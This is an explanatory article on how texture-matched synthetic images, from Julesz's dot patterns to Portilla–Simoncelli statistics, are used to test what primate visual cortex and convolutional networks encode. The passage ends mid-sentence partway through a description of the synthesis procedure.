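# Texture-matched synthetic images as a test of what vision networks encode

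## What it means to match images on their statistics

Texture-matched synthetic images are computer-generated pictures that share a chosen set of measurements with a photograph and are otherwise random. Vision researchers use them to find out what a visual system registers and ignores. They compare how a neuron, or one stage of an artificial neural network, responds to the photograph, a synthetic match and a control image. The approach goes back to 1962, when the vision scientist Béla Julesz asked which differences between two patterns people notice without effort. Neuroscientists have since applied it to monkey and human visual cortex, and computer scientists to networks that recognise objects.

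Texture suits this kind of work. *Representation of Naturalistic Image Structure in the Primate Visual Cortex*, by Movshon and Simoncelli, describes texture as the parts of an image filled with repeated elements that vary with some randomness in position, size or colour, such as leaves, pebbles or tree bark. Two photographs of the same bark differ at nearly every pixel but still look like the same material, so what they share must be in averages across the image.

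### Statistics and matched images

An image statistic is the average of some measurement over an image or a region of it. Victor, Conte and Chubb (2017), in *Textures as Probes of Visual Processing*, call mean brightness a first-order statistic because each measurement uses one point. The product of the brightness values at two points a fixed distance apart, averaged over the image, is second-order because each measurement uses two points.

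A row of eight pixels is enough to show how this works. Bright pixels have the value +1 and dark pixels −1, and the ends of the row join to form a ring so that every pixel has a neighbour on its right. Each row below has four bright and four dark pixels, so its mean is 0 and its variance is 1. The average product of two pixels is therefore also their correlation.

| Row | Pixels | Product of neighbours | Product of pixels two apart | Product of three in a row |
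|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | + − + − + − + − | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| B | + + + + − − − − | +0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| C | + + − + + − − − | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| D | + + + − − + − − | 0 | −0.5 | +0.5 |

All four rows have the same mean and variance. The neighbour correlation separates A from B, and both from C and D. Row A has a correlation far from zero, but its bright pixels never sit side by side. In *Efficient processing of natural scenes in visual cortex*, Tesileanu, Piasini and Balasubramanian (2022) warn against assuming that such a correlation means they do.

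C and D are matched images. They have the same mean, variance and neighbour correlation, but their bright pixels fall in different places. Four bright pixels can be placed in eight positions in 70 ways, and 36 of these have a neighbour correlation of 0. Picking one of the 36 at random, with each equally likely, produces a row that is as random as its statistics allow. Victor and colleagues call such images maximum-entropy textures, where entropy is a measure of randomness. This randomness keeps out structure that the researcher did not intend.

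When images have thousands of pixels, too many of them share a photograph's statistics to list. A common alternative is to start from random noise and adjust it until its statistics match the photograph's. Different starting noise produces a different image. The synthetic images matched to one photograph form a texture family.

### Power spectrum and phase

Rows C and D also have equal correlations at separations of three and four pixels, which the table doesn't show (all of them are 0). The two rows therefore share every pairwise correlation, which means they have the same power spectrum.

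Any image is a sum of gratings, which are patterns of smoothly alternating light and dark bars. Each grating has an orientation, a spatial frequency (the number of bars per unit of distance), a strength and a phase (the position of its bars). The power spectrum records the squared strength of every grating but not its phase. It contains the same information as the full set of pairwise correlations between pixels, and a standard calculation called the Fourier transform converts one into the other.

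This gives researchers their most common control image, spectrally matched noise. Victor and colleagues describe one method, which filters uncorrelated noise to give each grating the desired strength while leaving the phases random. The noise keeps the original image's balance of coarse and fine detail and its dominant orientations. It loses the edges, because an edge forms only where the bars of many gratings line up.

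Photographs of natural scenes typically have a spectrum in which power falls with the square of spatial frequency. Victor (2026), in *Narrowing the gap between analytically convenient and naturalistic stimuli*, points out that images constrained only to have this spectrum do not look natural in any way. They lack the higher-order statistics of natural scenes, which the brightness distribution and power spectrum do not determine. The last column of the table shows one such statistic. Row D has a run of three bright pixels and row C has a run of three dark ones, a difference that no pairwise measurement detects.

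### How filters measure statistics

A visual system can measure the correlation between neighbouring pixels without multiplying them pair by pair. Movshon and Simoncelli describe models of early vision as cascades that repeat filtering, rectification and averaging at each stage. The eight-pixel rows show why these operations are enough. A filter that subtracts from each pixel its right-hand neighbour has outputs that average 0 for every row, so the plain average cannot distinguish the rows. If the system squares the outputs before averaging, it gets 4 for A, 1 for B and 2 for both C and D. Each result equals 2 minus twice the neighbour correlation.

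Averaging a filter's squared output reflects only pairwise correlations, so no single filter treated this way can separate row C from row D. Rectification, which sets negative values to zero, can separate them. Summing three adjacent pixels, subtracting 2, rectifying and averaging gives 1/8 for row D and 0 for row C.

A convolutional neural network, the type of image-recognition program that most of this research examines, applies such operations many times. Each filter is a small grid of weights, say 3 by 3. The network slides it across the image, and at each position multiplies the weights by the values beneath them and adds up the results. These sums form a grid called a feature map. The network then rectifies the map and, in many layers, pools it, replacing each small block with its largest or average value. Each layer after the first filters the maps from the previous one, and the final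 layers convert the last maps into a score for each object class. Training adjusts the weights using labelled photographs, often from ImageNet, a collection that sorts images into 1,000 classes.

A unit's receptive field is the part of the image that can affect it. In this example, the receptive field of a first-layer unit is 3 pixels across. If the network then pools over 2-by-2 blocks, a 3-by-3 filter in the second layer covers 8 pixels across. *Shape or Texture* (2021) cites studies in which early layers respond to edges and blobs, and deeper layers to more complex patterns.

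The visual cortex of primates has a roughly similar order. Signals from the eyes pass through the thalamus to V1, the primary visual cortex, where each neuron responds to a small patch of the scene and responds most strongly to a certain orientation and scale. In models, V1's simple cells are rectified oriented filters, and its complex cells average over simple cells that share an orientation but differ in position. V1 projects strongly to V2, whose receptive fields are about twice as wide as V1's at the same distance from the centre of gaze. V2 is followed by V4 and then IT, the inferotemporal cortex, where neurons respond to particular objects and scenes.

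The role of V2 was unclear for a long time. According to Movshon and Simoncelli, its neurons are selective for the same properties as V1 neurons, such as orientation, spatial frequency and colour, and simple test patterns showed little difference between the two areas. Finding out what V2 adds requires images that are more complex than gratings but still differ in known ways.

### The two inferences and their controls

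The method relies on two inferences. If a system responds differently to images that differ only in statistic S, it is sensitive to S. If it responds the same way to images that share S and differ in everything else tested, it discards those other differences.

Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2024), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, give definitions that make both ideas exact. Let R be the response and N the other features of the image. H(S) is the uncertainty about S, and I(S; R) is the amount by which knowing R reduces it. A vertical bar means "with this held fixed". Then:

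conditional sensitivity = I(S; R | N) / H(S | N)

invariance = 1 − I(N; R | S) / H(R | S)

Conditional sensitivity is the share of the uncertainty about S that the response removes once the other features are known. Invariance drops below 1 when other features account for some of the response with S fixed.

A test of sensitivity needs a control that holds N fixed. Pohl and colleagues illustrate this with apples. Suppose an experimenter looks for a brain response to ripeness using a variety whose ripe apples are red and unripe apples are green. A response to colour will pass for a response to ripeness until the experimenter adds apples that are green and ripe. Similarly, a neuron that fires more for a picture of bark than for a blank screen may be responding to contrast or orientation. Spectrally matched noise has the same contrast and orientations as the bark, so neither can explain a difference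 between the responses to the bark and the noise. Researchers often report this difference as a modulation index, which is the response to texture minus the response to noise, divided by the sum of the two responses.

Images that differ only in S are an ideal, though. In the ring of eight pixels, a mean of 0 forces the correlations at the seven possible shifts to add up to −1, so raising the neighbour correlation means lowering another. Victor and colleagues note that, more generally, changing one texture parameter may require changing others. In a large image the compensation does not vanish, but it can spread thinly over many separations.

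Chance details of a single image can also produce a difference. Ziemba, Goris and colleagues (2024) note in *Neuronal and Behavioral Responses to Naturalistic Texture Images in Macaque Monkeys* that differences between matched samples of the same texture account for a substantial part of the variation in V1 and V2 responses. The comparison therefore has to use many samples of both the texture and the noise.

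Invariance needs a different control, because a system that registers nothing also passes the test. If R is pure noise, I(N; R | S) is zero and the invariance is exactly 1. The experimenter must therefore also change S and show that the response changes. Even then, the conclusion applies only to the differences tested. We would expect equal responses to C and D from a system that computes the neighbour correlation, but also from one that computes the whole power spectrum. The row + + − − + + − − would distinguish these two systems, because its neighbour correlation is also 0 but its correlation at a distance of two pixels is −1. Researchers call two physically different images metamers when an observer cannot distinguish them.

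### Why photographs alone cannot settle the question

Even with responses to thousands of photographs, it is hard to work out which statistics drive them, because statistics vary together in photographs. Victor and colleagues note that some kinds of features tend to occur together in natural scenes, which makes it hard to identify the computation behind a response. The problem affects even well-known findings. Some V4 neurons appear to encode the curvature of an object's outline, but *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network* raises the possibility that they are also selective for textures or colours of a few objects that matter to the monkey. More photographs help only if some of them contain unusual combinations of statistics. Faults in models fitted to natural images can go unnoticed for a related reason, and *In Praise of Artifice Reloaded* recommends using artificial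 stimuli to expose them.

There is also a good case for using photographs. Victor argues that noise ensembles, which work well for the retina and V1, miss critical aspects of what neurons in V4 and beyond respond to. Such a neuron may respond to only a tiny fraction of all possible images, and photographs are far more likely than random noise to include one of them.

Matched images are a compromise between natural and controlled images. They share enough with a photograph to drive neurons beyond V1, and the researcher knows which statistics the synthesis imposed. However, the synthesis may also constrain properties that nobody has specified, and Pohl and colleagues caution that a dependence found in a controlled experiment may not hold in natural surroundings.

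### Three senses of "encodes"

When researchers say that a brain area or a network layer encodes a statistic, they mean either that its average response changes with the statistic, that a decoder can recover the statistic from its responses, or that the final decision depends on the statistic. One of these can be true while another is false.

If half the neurons in an area fire more for naturalistic texture than for spectrally matched noise and half fire less, the average response can be the same for both, while a decoder that reads the neurons individually can still tell them apart. Ziemba and colleagues recorded a similar pattern in macaque V1. The mean modulation index was only 0.01 there, compared with 0.09 in V2, but V1 contained similar numbers of texture-preferring and noise-preferring neurons, and each group fired about 6 impulses per second more for its preferred kind of image. That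 difference is probably an overestimate, because sorting noisy neurons by preference creates part of it. The researchers also trained two macaques to judge whether a patch was closer to texture or to noise. Single neurons were on average 18 times less sensitive than the monkeys' judgements in V1 and about 10 times less sensitive in V2.

Decoding has its own weakness, because the presence of information shows little by itself. Processing can preserve or lose information about an image but cannot create it, so any information about a texture in V2 is already present in the retina, though in a different format. Experimenters therefore usually use only linear decoders, which take a weighted sum of the responses, on the assumption that the next stage could do the same. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) stress in *Use and usability* that success with such a decoder shows that information is available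 in a convenient form, but not that the system uses it. They mention a convolutional network trained only to name objects, in which a linear decoder can recover an object's pose from the intermediate layers but not from the output.

Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, found a similar gap between the information decodable from a network and the information it uses to classify images. They gave networks images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. AlexNet, an early convolutional network, chose the shape's class 16.4% of the time and the texture's class 41.8%. Across the networks studied, a decoder could extract more shape information from the later layers than the classifications reflected, so a layer can encode shape in the decoding sense even when the decision makes little use of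 it.

The link to the decision is harder to establish in animals. Ziemba and colleagues showed two monkeys ambiguous patches, halfway between texture and noise, and checked whether a neuron's firing predicted the monkey's choice. It did in both V1 and V2 of one monkey, but in neither area of the other. Even a positive result in both monkeys would not have been conclusive, because activity can accompany a choice without causing it. Pohl and colleagues regard direct intervention as the strongest evidence. Their example comes from the motion-sensitive area MT, where electrically stimulating neurons that prefer one direction made monkeys more likely to report motion in that direction.

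## Dot patterns with controlled correlations, from 1962

At Bell Laboratories, Julesz used a computer to fill neighbouring regions with random dots that followed different statistical rules. He asked whether people could see the boundary between two regions at a glance. If the regions had the same statistics up to order N, anyone who saw the boundary at a glance must have detected a difference in their higher-order statistics.

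In 1962 Béla Julesz proposed the Julesz conjecture, which holds that people cannot distinguish two textures at a glance if the textures have identical second-order statistics. For dots with only two brightness levels, this means that the textures have the same mean and power spectrum. The conjecture implied that people do not use higher-order statistics to distinguish textures at a glance.

Julesz helped refute his own conjecture. He and three colleagues reported exceptions in 1973, and in 1978 he, Edgar Gilbert and Jonathan Victor published a pair of textures, "even" and "odd", that agree in every one-, two- and three-point statistic but look different. People still missed many other higher-order differences, so the order of a statistic could not by itself explain which differences they saw. In 1981 Julesz turned to textons, local features such as elongated blobs, line ends and crossings.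 In this theory, people see a boundary where the density of some texton changes. But someone has to decide which features count as textons, and the theory has no general procedure for finding them in an arbitrary image. Correlations don't have this problem, and Victor and his colleagues kept working with them.

### The even texture

In an even texture, whose pixels are again +1 or −1, the four pixels of every 2-by-2 block multiply to +1, so every block has an even number of dark pixels. Fair coin flips set the pixels in the first row and first column. Each remaining pixel completes a block that already has three values, so it must equal their product. A 64-by-64 texture takes 127 coin flips, compared with 4,096 for random dots.

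A block can take 16 forms, 8 of which have an even number of dark pixels: one has none, six have two and one has four. Any three pixels in a block behave like independent coin flips and together determine the fourth, so each of these eight forms has probability 1/8.

| Top row | Bottom row | Top-left pixel | Product of top two | Product of all but bottom right | Product of all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
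| + + | + + | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| + + | − − | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| − − | + + | −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| − − | − − | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| + − | + − | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| + − | − + | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| − + | + − | −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| − + | − + | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| **Average** | | **0** | **0** | **0** | **1** |

Swapping any two pixel positions leaves the set of eight blocks unchanged, so the other single pixels, pairs and triples also average 0. For random dots all four averages are 0, so only the four-point average differs between the two textures within a block.

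The product of two pixels further apart also averages 0. Every row of an even texture is either a copy of the first row or its negative, so each pixel is the product of a random sign for its row and a random sign for its column. Two different pixels are in different rows, different columns, or both, so at least one random sign does not cancel in their product, which is as likely to be −1 as +1. The even texture therefore has the same flat power spectrum as random dots. The odd texture uses the other eight blocks, which have one or three dark pixels, and its four-point average is −1.

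### Why squaring a filter's output fails

The square of a filter's output contains products of at most two different pixels. In both the even texture and random dots, the products of two different pixels average to 0, leaving only the sum of the filter's squared weights, which does not depend on the texture. This holds for a filter of any size or shape.

A filter that simply adds up the four pixels of a block makes a good example. In the even texture its output is 4, 0 or −4. In the odd texture it is 2 or −2, and in random dots it can be any of the five values. The averages after three different nonlinear operations are:

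| Operation on the block sum | Random dots | Even | Odd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Set negative values to zero | 0.75 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Raise to the fourth power | 40 | 64 | 16 |

Rectification separates the textures, as it did the eight-pixel rows C and D. The fourth power also separates them because it contains products of four different pixels. A system that squares, filters and squares again computes such products too.

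People do see the difference, though not very efficiently. In *Interaction of luminance and higher-order statistics in texture discrimination*, Victor, Chubb and Conte (2005) showed four practised observers a 64-by-64 array for 160 milliseconds. One strip had a different texture from the rest, and the observers had to say which of four positions it occupied. They were right about 72% of the time when 68% to 82% of the blocks were of one type, even or odd (random dots have 50% of each). To do equally well with brightness, they needed only 56% to 59% of the pixels to be one colour. Relative to an ideal observer that uses all the evidence in the image, their efficiency was about 0.05 for brightness and 0.004 for the four-point statistic.

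### Ten statistics and the maximum-entropy rule

The even texture varies one statistic. In 2012 Victor and Mary Conte published a complete set of statistics for 2-by-2 blocks of black and white pixels. Four pixels give 15 possible products: 4 single pixels, 6 pairs, 4 triples and 1 set of four. Some of these products must have equal averages because the texture follows the same rule everywhere. The four single pixels share one average, the two horizontal pairs share another and the two vertical pairs share a third. The two diagonal pairs each have their own. That leaves one first-order statistic, four second-order, four third-order and one fourth-order, or ten in all.

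Fixing one statistic still allows a huge number of images, and some would ruin an experiment. For example, vertical stripes and a blank field both have a four-point average of 1. An observer who picked out stripes from random dots could be relying on orientation alone.

The maximum-entropy rule solves this problem. When the four-point average is 1, it makes every permitted image equally likely. Of the 2¹²⁷ permitted images of 64 by 64 pixels, only 2⁶⁴ consist of vertical stripes, so such stripes almost never occur. For a weaker correlation α, each new pixel completes an even block with probability (1 + α)/2. Any difference between the responses to this texture and to random dots must then come from α or its consequences.

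α also affects the correlations in larger rectangles, because the product of a larger rectangle's corners equals the product of all the blocks inside it. If α is 0.5, the corners of a two-block rectangle have an average product of 0.25. A neuron that responds to the texture may therefore be responding to these larger rectangles.

### Natural scenes and human sensitivity

With a complete set of statistics, researchers could ask why people see some correlations more easily than others. To find out, Tkačik, Prentice and colleagues (2010), in *Local statistics in natural scenes predict the saliency of synthetic textures*, measured four-point correlations in photographs of the African savannah. They used several arrangements of four pixels for which Victor and Conte already had human thresholds. As Tesileanu and colleagues recount, the arrangements fell into two groups. People easily distinguished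 textures from noise when the arrangement's correlations in the photographs were reliably positive, but had difficulty with even the strongest textures when those correlations averaged close to zero.

In *Variance predicts salience in central sensory processing* (2014), Hermundstad, Briguglio and colleagues extended the comparison to the statistics of the 2-by-2 block. They cut 724 photographs into as many as 249,780 patches, evened out the average power spectrum and made half the pixels in each patch black and half white. This fixed the mean and left nine statistics, and they calculated how much each varied between patches. Four observers then looked for a textured strip among random dots, or a random strip in a textured background, in images shown for 120 milliseconds. Each observer made 47,520 judgements.

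The statistics ranked in the same order by how much they varied across the photographs and by how sensitive observers were to them. Horizontal and vertical pairs came first, then diagonal pairs, the four-point statistic and finally the three-point statistics. Hermundstad and colleagues treated the nine standard deviations and the nine sensitivities as two vectors and measured their alignment, with 1 as a perfect match. The result was between 0.987 and 0.999, depending on how they processed the photographs.

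That number is weaker evidence than it looks, because lists of positive numbers tend to score high on this measure. The lists 3, 2, 1 and 2, 3, 1 have their largest items in different places but still score 0.93. The permutation tests are better evidence, since so close a match rarely arose by chance (p ≤ 0.0003). Hermundstad and colleagues also predicted how pairs of statistics combine, with scores of 0.953 to 0.977. The four-point statistic fits poorly in one respect. In photographs it varies two to six times as much on the positive side as on the negative side, but human sensitivity to the two sides differs by at most a factor of 1.2.

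Their explanation is efficient coding, the theory that nervous systems use limited resources to carry as much useful information as possible. The brain has to estimate a texture's statistics from a limited number of pixels, so its estimates are noisy. If a statistic barely varies between scenes, most of the variation in its estimate is noise, so the brain should devote few resources to that statistic. But the theory predicts the opposite when output capacity is the main limit, as in the optic nerve, where the most variable signals should be amplified less. The ranking therefore supports efficient coding only if sampling is the main limit in the cortex.

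### Recordings from V1 and V2

Earlier recordings by Victor and others found that neurons in the cortex were sensitive to the even and odd textures, but neurons in the lateral geniculate nucleus, the visual part of the thalamus, were not. In *Visual processing of informative multipoint correlations arises primarily in V2*, Yu, Schmid and Victor (2015) recorded 269 neurons in V1 and 152 in V2 of anaesthetised macaques. They used seven sets of 1,024 black-and-white checkerboards, each 16 by 16. One set was random, one was even, one was odd, and two had opposite values of a three-point statistic. The remaining two had correlations that people hardly notice and that can be predicted from simpler statistics in natural scenes.

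Seven sets make 21 pairs. For each neuron, the researchers counted the fraction of pairs to which it responded differently. The mean was 0.027 in V1 and 0.081 in V2, and it varied with the layer of cortex:

| Layers of cortex | V1 | V2 |
|---|---|---|
| Upper | 0.033 | 0.162 |
| Input | 0.025 | 0.101 |
| Lower | 0.045 | 0.052 |

The typical neuron in the upper layers of V2 distinguished two or three of the 21 pairs, while the typical neuron in every other group distinguished none. V2 still scored higher when the researchers compared neurons with equally large receptive fields, so field size did not explain the gap between the areas. The two sets that people hardly notice contributed little to the scores.

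Yu and colleagues argue that V2 computes much of this sensitivity itself, since V1 sends it signals mainly from layers with low scores. Scores rose from V2's input layer to its upper layers, which fits this argument, but the rise narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.053). People are only about 25% less sensitive to the odd texture than to the even one, whereas the neurons' score was much lower for the odd texture. Larger rectangles may help explain this difference. In an odd texture, the corners of any rectangle that covers two blocks multiply to +1, so neurons that detect even correlations at a coarser scale could contribute to what people see.

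### Rats and newly hatched chicks

If the ranking comes from natural scenes, other animals should share it. In *Rat sensitivity to multipoint statistics is predicted by efficient coding*, Caramellino, Piasini and colleagues (2021) trained 37 rats in four groups to lick one spout for a structured texture and another for random dots. Each group learned one statistic: brightness, horizontal pairs, one of the three-point statistics or the four-point statistic. The rats were most sensitive to brightness and pairs, less sensitive to the four-point statistic and least sensitive to the three-point one.

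The order of training did not explain the difference between the three-point and four-point textures. Rats did better when they switched from the three-point texture to the four-point texture, and worse when they switched the other way. The alignment was 0.986 with natural scenes (p = 0.07) and 0.990 with people (p = 0.05), but the numerical comparison is weak because only three of the statistics overlapped with the human study.

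Tests on adult rats can't show whether evolution or experience set their sensitivities, because the rats have already had so much visual experience. Zanon, Lemaire and colleagues (2026), in *Predisposed and learned preferences for multipoint visual statistics*, hatched chicks in darkness and let each choose between two screens, one showing a structured texture and the other random dots. Across the experiments, they tested 671 chicks and analysed the 529 that made a choice. Groups of chicks distinguished the brightness pattern and horizontal pairs from random dots from the start, and the four-point pattern from the sixth minute. They showed no consistent preference for or against the three-point pattern.

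Zanon and colleagues conclude that efficient coding is largely inborn. Their evidence for the ranking is weaker than the rat data, because a preference is an indirect measure of what an animal can see. Males preferred random dots to horizontal pairs, while females at first preferred the pairs. The researchers reversed the scores of any subgroup that favoured random dots on average, so that a preference in either direction would count as discrimination. This can make small preferences look more consistent.

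A second experiment complicates the ranking further. Female chicks spent a day with either a pattern or random dots, then chose between the two. They avoided both the three-point and the four-point pattern, regardless of which option they had been raised with, and showed no preference between the horizontal-pair pattern and random dots. So chicks could distinguish the three-point pattern from random dots, at least after a day of exposure. Those in the first experiment may have shown no preference because they weren't interested.

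### Tests on trained networks

Zanon and colleagues tested whether the ranking arose because some patterns contain less evidence than others. They trained a linear classifier to separate textures from random dots in 12-by-12 images. Its accuracy depended on the strength of a correlation but not on its type, so the three-point patterns are not intrinsically harder. However, the classifier received counts of the 16 possible blocks as input. A network that starts from pixels would have to learn the nonlinear step that produces those counts.

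Nobody seems to have published a test of object-recognition networks on these binary patterns. A single rectified 2-by-2 filter can separate random dots from even textures, so a convolutional network can do so in principle. A test could show whether training on photographs produces suitable filters, and whether the network's sensitivities follow the ranking found in people.

Related papers address parts of the question. *Recurrent Network Dynamics; a Link between Form and Motion* (2017) models how multipoint correlations are processed, using a recurrent network, in which units feed signals back to one another. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) argues that deep networks find correlations above second order when they classify images. In its example, three-point correlations separate handwritten digits better than two-point correlations do, but this is only indirect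 evidence that a network relies on them.

In *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks*, De Paolis, Anselmi and colleagues (2026) tested twelve trained networks on 5,640 photographs of textures that people had sorted into 47 classes, such as striped or woven. They grouped the photographs by the correlations between each network's feature maps. The best grouping captured about 2.7 of a possible 5.5 bits of information about the human classes. Networks with higher scores on Brain-Score, a set of benchmarks for predicting primate neural responses and behaviour, did not match the human classes better (r = −0.13 for the average score). But with only twelve networks, a correlation would have to reach about 0.58 to be significant.

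### Control and distance from natural images

Binary textures look very different from natural scenes. Yu and colleagues consider this an advantage because it tests whether a theory derived from photographs can predict responses to images unlike those it was built on. The textures also rule out familiar objects, contrast and orientation as explanations when a V2 neuron distinguishes even from odd textures.

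A limitation of the experiments is that they isolate differences that rarely occur alone. Victor and colleagues pointed out in 2005 that few if any natural boundaries involve a change in higher-order statistics without a change in lower-order ones. A neuron's response to a four-point correlation alone may therefore be a poor guide to what the neuron contributes when brightness, contrast and orientation change too.

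Adding shades of grey makes the patterns a little more like photographs. *Efficient coding of natural scene statistics predicts discrimination thresholds for grayscale textures* (2019) used three brightness levels and again found that natural scene statistics predicted human thresholds well. But the researchers could not reliably measure thresholds for most textures beyond second order, because people were too insensitive to them. The evidence for higher-order sensitivity in this line of work therefore comes mainly from two-level patterns.

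The number of statistics also grows too fast for the method to work on ordinary photographs. With G brightness levels, a 2-by-2 block has G⁴ − 2G² + G independent statistics, which is 10 for two levels, 66 for three, and about 4.3 billion for the 256 levels of a typical digital photograph. Even then, a 2-by-2 block is far too small to contain a leaf or a pebble. To synthesize textures that resemble photographs, researchers had to choose a much smaller set of statistics, which they took from the outputs of filters like those in models of V1.

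## Synthesizing natural-looking textures from filter statistics, 1995 to 2000

A practical way to match photographs came from computer graphics. Programs that draw three-dimensional objects often wrap a photograph of wood or stone around them, but the photograph is usually too small, and repeating it leaves visible seams. Heeger and Bergen (1995), in *Pyramid-Based Texture Analysis/Synthesis*, generated as much of a material as the user wanted from one small sample. They relied on a theory of human vision that two textures are often hard to tell apart if they produce similar distributions of outputs in a bank of oriented filters.

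### Matching the histogram of each filter

A histogram records how often a filter's output takes each value. The histogram of a filter that adds up a 2-by-2 block can distinguish the even texture from the odd one, which the filter's average squared output cannot do.

Heeger and Bergen took their filters from the steerable pyramid, which splits an image into subbands, each holding the detail at one scale and orientation. The program first separates the finest detail from the rest of the image, then filters the rest at four orientations. It shrinks a blurred copy of the rest to half its width and height, filters that copy at the same four orientations, and repeats these steps for coarser scales. The process is reversible, so the program can alter the subbands and turn them back into an image.

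Synthesis starts from white noise, in which every pixel is independent of the others. The program matches the noise's pixel histogram to the photograph's, builds a pyramid for each image, and replaces each value in a noise subband with the value of the same rank in the photograph's corresponding subband. If four noise outputs are 3, −2, 1 and 0, and the photograph's are 9, 0, 0 and 0, the 3 becomes 9 and the others become 0. Changing one value in a subband adds or removes a small oriented patch in the picture, so adjusting individual values can produce visible structure. Turning the pyramid back into a picture disturbs the pixel histogram, so the program repeats the cycle about five times. Many more repetitions introduce artifacts because the filters are slightly imperfect.

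The results resemble the originals for stucco, fur, gravel, denim and sand. The method fails on nearly periodic patterns such as wood grain, and on mosaics of large elements such as coral. It also fails on hay and on some marble, where the main orientation changes from place to place and fine lines extend over long distances. A histogram counts the strong outputs of a filter but doesn't record whether they line up.

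### A texture as a probability distribution, and as a set

Zhu, Wu and Mumford (1998), in *Filters, Random Fields and Maximum Entropy (FRAME)*, also matched filter histograms, but they wanted an explicit probability for every possible image. Among all the distributions with the right histograms, they chose the one with maximum entropy, which has the form

p(image) = (1/Z) exp[−Σ λₖ(rₖ)]

Here rₖ is the output of filter k at one position, and the sum runs over all filters and positions. Each λₖ is a curve that makes some outputs of filter k more probable than others, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. To find the curves, the program draws an image from the current distribution, compares its histograms with the photograph's, adjusts the curves and draws again.

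The program also chooses the filters, adding at each step the one whose histogram differs most between the photograph and the current synthetic image. For a photograph of animal fur, it first chose a small filter that compares a point with its surroundings. The mismatch for that filter fell from 0.611 to 0.035, on a scale from 0 to 1, and five more filters were enough for a good likeness. An image of 128 by 128 pixels took about 27 billion operations, or roughly a day of computing.

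FRAME reproduced some regular patterns that simpler statistical models could not, but a synthetic fabric had misplaced lines in two spots. The model also assumes that a texture is the same everywhere, so when a photograph of cheetah skin was darker in one corner, the synthetic version spread the bright pixels evenly. Zhu and colleagues expected patterns such as oriental rugs to need much more sophisticated features.

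Zhu, Liu and Wu (2000), in *Exploring Texture Ensembles by Efficient Markov Chain Monte Carlo*, defined a texture as the set of all images that share given statistics, in the limit of infinitely large images, and named this set the Julesz ensemble. For large images, drawing from the set with equal probability is equivalent to drawing from the FRAME distribution, so there is no need to fit FRAME's curves. This made it feasible to match the histograms of 56 filters at once, each with an error below 1%. The largest filter was 19 pixels wide, and patterns that repeated over longer distances came out scrambled.

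These results led to a disagreement about which statistics a texture model needs. Zhu and colleagues argued that histograms of single filters suffice for general texture appearance, and that Heeger and Bergen's failures may come from loose matching. A theorem in the FRAME paper supports this view in principle, since the histograms of all possible linear filters determine the whole distribution. But using all of them would require infinitely many filters, each as large as the image. The alternative is to keep a small, fixed set of filters and measure how their outputs vary together.

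### The Portilla–Simoncelli statistics

Portilla and Simoncelli (2000) took this second route in *A Parametric Texture Model Based on Joint Statistics of Complex Wavelet Coefficients*, finding their statistics by trial and error. They started with correlations alone, synthesized a large library of textures, picked out the worst group of failures, and added a statistic that captured the missing feature. They then checked that each older statistic was still needed for at least one texture.

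Their version of the steerable pyramid has four scales and four orientations, which gives 16 oriented subbands, plus one for the finest detail and one for the blurred remainder. Each oriented filter is a pair, in which one filter responds best to a line at its centre and the other to an edge. The two outputs can be treated as the coordinates of a point, whose distance from zero is the magnitude and whose angle is the phase. The magnitude measures how much structure there is at that scale and orientation. The phase depends on whether that structure is more like a line or an edge, and on where it lies relative to the filter.

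| Group | What it measures | Number | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel statistics | Mean, variance, skewness, kurtosis and range of the pixels; skewness and kurtosis of blurred copies; variance of the finest detail | 17 | The balance of light and dark is wrong |
| Autocorrelations | Products of nearby values in each blurred copy | 125 | Repeating patterns and long-range correlations break down |
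| Magnitude correlations | Products of magnitudes at nearby positions, orientations and scales | 472 | High-contrast points no longer form lines and edges |
| Phase relations | Agreement in phase between neighbouring scales | 96 | Surfaces look flatter and shadows lose their detail |

A greyscale image has 710 statistics in total. Skewness measures how lopsided a histogram is, and kurtosis measures how heavy its tails are. The autocorrelations cover a 7 by 7 square of relative positions. Opposite positions give the same product, so each of the five blurred copies has 25 distinct values. The magnitudes need 25 values for each of the 16 subbands, plus a total of 24 for pairs of orientations at the same scale and 48 for pairs at neighbouring scales.

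The magnitudes need their own correlations because they can be correlated even when the filter outputs are not. Suppose two neighbouring filters both give 0 at half of all positions, and each gives 3 or −3 at the other half, with all four combinations of signs equally common. The products of the outputs average 0, so the outputs are uncorrelated, but the magnitudes are always both 3 or both 0, so they correlate perfectly. Similarly, if a pebble is lighter than the ground in some places and darker in others, the filters respond strongly all along its outline, but the signs cancel.

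The phase relations work differently. Near a line or edge, phase changes steadily with distance, and it changes twice as fast at one scale as at the next coarser one. Suppose the phase is θ at the feature itself. At distance x the coarse filter has phase θ + kx and the fine filter θ + 2kx, where k is a constant. Doubling the coarse phase and subtracting the fine one gives

2(θ + kx) − (θ + 2kx) = θ

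so the result no longer depends on distance. It is 0° for a white line, 180° for a dark line, and 90° or −90° for an edge, depending on which side is brighter. Averaged over the image, the relation therefore records which kinds of feature dominate. Shading produces intermediate values, which helps explain why synthetic surfaces look flatter without this group.

The removal tests are only demonstrations, since Portilla and Simoncelli judged the images by eye and showed two failures for each group of statistics. Many textures need far fewer than 710 statistics, but removing any one group spoils some textures. The full set reproduces both dot textures in a pair from Julesz's 1978 paper that have identical three-point statistics. The two textures differ most in their magnitude correlations.

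### From white noise to a matched image

The synthesis program measures the 710 values in a photograph and then changes white noise until its values agree:

1. It fills an image with random pixels that have the photograph's mean and variance, and decomposes the image into a pyramid.
2. Starting at the coarsest scale, it adjusts the magnitude correlations within that scale. At finer scales it also adjusts the magnitude and phase relations with the scale below.
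3. It adds the adjusted subbands to the blurred image, corrects that image's autocorrelation, skewness and kurtosis, and moves on to the next finer scale.
4. It adds the finest detail, with its variance corrected, and imposes the pixel statistics.
5. It decomposes the new image and repeats the process, usually about 50 times.

Each correction tries to change the image as little as possible. For a statistic φ with target value c, the basic rule is

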